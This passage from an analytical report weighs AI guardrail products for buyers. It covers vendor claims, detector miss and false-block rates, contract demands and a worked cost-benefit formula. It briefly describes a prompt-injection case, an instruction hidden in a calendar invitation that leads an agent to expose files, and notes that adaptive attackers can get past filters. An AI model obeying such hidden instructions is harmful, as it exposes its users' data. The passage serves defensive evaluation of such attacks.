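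But customers want fewer suppliers. In ETR's surveys, the share of organisations that expected to add security vendors fell from 51% in 2024 to 35% in 2026. BCG found that most security chiefs had already consolidated their vendors in 18 of the 24 product categories it tracks. Gartner expects larger companies to keep buying the start-ups. The Wiz example can be read both ways, since Google agreed to buy the company in 2025.

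Felicis has invested in Runlayer, one of the start-ups its respondents named, so it has a stake in this argument. Yet even Storm and colleagues expect established companies to win the market for output filters and basic prompt security, and that seems right. Companies will probably still need checks outside the model in five years, but they may buy most text filters as part of other products or services.

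The retailer should sign for one year at a time, keep its policies and test cases in its own files, and have the right to leave with its logs if another company buys the supplier.

### The claim that guardrails are oversold

Some of the research discussed earlier supports this complaint, including Ball, Gluch and colleagues' proofs about the limits of filters and the high false-block rates that Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia measured in jailbreak detectors.

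The analyst firm KuppingerCole criticizes vendors more broadly for rarely supporting their claims with tests that others could repeat. Guardrail buyers mostly lack the independent results that firewall buyers can compare. At a conference covered by CIO Dive, Gartner analyst Avivah Litan told companies to keep validating that products are "doing what they say they're doing".

The paper that makes KuppingerCole's criticism also contains a test score that needs careful reading. SecureIQ Lab tested F5's guardrail product against 19,679 attacks in early 2026 and gave it a composite score of 98.36%. If that score is the share of attacks blocked, about 320 got through. If each attempt independently had a 1.64% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 42 attempts. A composite score can also hide a weakness in one category. A product that blocks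 every attack in nine equally weighted categories but only 84% in the tenth still averages 98.4%.

F5 has conceded part of the criticism. Its chief product officer, Kunal Anand, wrote when announcing the Zenity deal that "inspecting traffic is necessary but no longer sufficient", as Otto reports. In Anand's example, an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation leads an agent to expose files through steps that are all permitted. If a text filter misses the instruction, it has nothing else to catch. Anand was also promoting a second product, but his point is sound and matches what Ray found when testing a text guard on agents' actions.

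The vendors' best reply is that a check can be worth having even if some attackers get past it. NSS Labs, which writes guides for security buyers, adds that a safer model can't by itself enforce a company's policies or produce evidence for an audit. Vendors can also cite good results, such as the sharp fall in successful browser attacks on Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's added safeguards.

Among ordinary companies, BCG found that those with more AI-specific controls were far less likely to report serious harm from exploited AI vulnerabilities or leaks to AI tools. But these companies are probably better at security in general, so the controls may explain only part of the difference.

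The critics are right about the advertised percentages, and a company facing a determined attacker shouldn't rely on those figures. But the critics haven't shown that the products are a waste of money. A check that misses 15% of incidents can still pay for itself if the buyer knows that miss rate and what the check's mistakes cost.

### What to demand before signing

The retailer should get the following from any supplier before it pays for more than a trial:

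| Demand | What the supplier should provide |
|---|---|
| Error rates on the buyer's own traffic | Miss rate and false-block rate on the buyer's past messages, both at the same threshold |
| Tests by adaptive attackers | Results from testers who saw each verdict and tried again, with the number of attempts |
| Delay | The time taken by the slowest 1% of checks, as well as the average |
| Coverage of actions | A list of actions the product can block, separate from those it can only record |
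| Log ownership | Export of every verdict, including decisions to allow, during the contract and after it |
| Behaviour on failure | A demonstration of what happens to each tool when the product is down |

A short trial gives only a rough estimate of how often a product misses violations. If the retailer tests the product on 40 known violations and it catches 34, the measured catch rate is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 93%. More cases would narrow that range, so they are worth collecting before the retailer signs a large contract.

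The delay a guard adds depends on how many checks run in a row. A refund conversation might need six, for the customer's message, two tool calls, two tool results and the reply. At 80 milliseconds each, they add 0.48 seconds, which few customers would mind. A guard that takes 1.1 seconds per check would add 6.6 seconds.

Coverage needs the closest attention. Frontier warns that a product may list all of a company's AI systems but control only some of them. The retailer should ask the supplier to block two test refunds, one issued by the assistant and one issued through the telephone team's software.

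Buyers should also ask who can change the rules. In Zenity's product, administrators describe forbidden behaviour in ordinary language, and an AI assistant turns the description into guardrails. Zenity says the product also updates the guardrails whenever users add an application. That saves work, but a rule could change without anyone testing the new version. The contract should let the buyer approve each change, or at least see it and undo it.

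### A worked budget

Suppose a company much larger than the retailer has two AI incidents a year that cost $400,000 each, and a product that would stop 85% of such losses. The product costs $250,000 a year. It also blocks 500 legitimate exchanges a day, like the service with a million daily exchanges described earlier, and each false block costs $2, about five minutes of staff time at $24 an hour. The yearly value of the product is

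*n* × *L* × *d* − 365 × *b* × *c* − *P*

where *n* is the number of incidents a year, *L* the loss from each, *d* the share stopped, *b* the number of false blocks a day, *c* the cost of each and *P* the price.

| | 500 false blocks a day | 1,000 false blocks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | $680,000 | $680,000 |
| Cost of false blocks | $365,000 | $730,000 |
| Price of the product | $250,000 | $250,000 |
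| Result | $65,000 gain | $300,000 loss |

In the first column, false blocks cost more than the product. The company breaks even at about 589 false blocks a day, only 18% above the assumed 500, or at $2.36 per false block instead of $2. Very few lost sales would raise the cost that much.

The head of security may never see that cost. If the security team pays for the product and customer service deals with the blocked customers, the security team's accounts show a gain of $430,000. Whoever approves the purchase should have both departments' figures, which is one good reason to have a buying committee.

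A company can use the same formula to choose a threshold. Suppose a less strict setting stops only 75% of losses but blocks just 200 legitimate exchanges a day. The company avoids $600,000 in losses, loses $146,000 to false blocks, and pays $250,000 for the product. Its net gain is $204,000, more than it would gain with the stricter setting.

The number of incidents is the least certain figure. A company that had two last year could have a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 a year, so the losses avoided could be from about $80,000 to $2.5 million. Records from several years or from similar companies would narrow this range. The product breaks even at 1.8 incidents a year, so a single year with one incident or none would make buying it look like a mistake.

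The company should also count only the losses its other controls would not prevent. If a free limit in its own software would prevent one of the two incidents, the product saves $340,000 and the company loses $275,000 by buying it.

The retailer's gate stops 19 improper refunds a month. If they average €150, that saves €34,200 a year. The gate also delays 400 legitimate refunds a month, which at €2 each costs €9,600 a year. The retailer therefore shouldn't pay more than about €24,600 a year for the gate, and it should be able to spend less because the gate is a few lines of code. A product priced for large companies would be a bad purchase for refunds alone.

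### A rare loss that could sink the company

The calculation so far assumes losses that the company can absorb. Suppose it also has a 1% chance each year of an $80 million loss, perhaps from an agent that leaks every customer's records, and the product would halve that chance. On average this saves another

0.5% × $80 million = $400,000

a year. Even with 1,000 false blocks a day, the result changes from a loss of $300,000 to a gain of $100,000. If insurance paid 90% of the large loss, the result would still be a loss of $260,000, so an AI exclusion could reverse the decision.

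The average also understates what the protection is worth to a company that might not survive the loss. Suppose the company is worth $100 million, so the loss would leave it with $20 million. Economists often model caution using the logarithm of wealth, which treats each halving of wealth as equally bad. Under that model, halving the 1% risk is worth about $790,000 a year, nearly twice the average saving. Shareholders who own small stakes in many companies may care less about one failure, but the company's employees, lenders and customers can't spread the risk so easily.

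A vendor can easily abuse this argument to justify almost any price by naming a large enough disaster. Nobody can verify a 1% annual chance from a few years of records, and the assumption that the product halves that chance is even less certain. A filter that stops 85% of ordinary incidents may do little against attackers who prepare for months. If it reduces the chance only from 1% to 0.9%, the average saving falls from $400,000 to $80,000, and with 1,000 false blocks a day the product loses money again.

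The company should therefore ask what else would reduce the same risk. If an engineer can limit the agent to one customer's records at a time for $20,000 of work, and this cuts the chance of the large loss from 1% to 0.1%, the change saves $720,000 a year on average. Using the product to halve the remaining 0.1% chance would then save only $40,000 a year.
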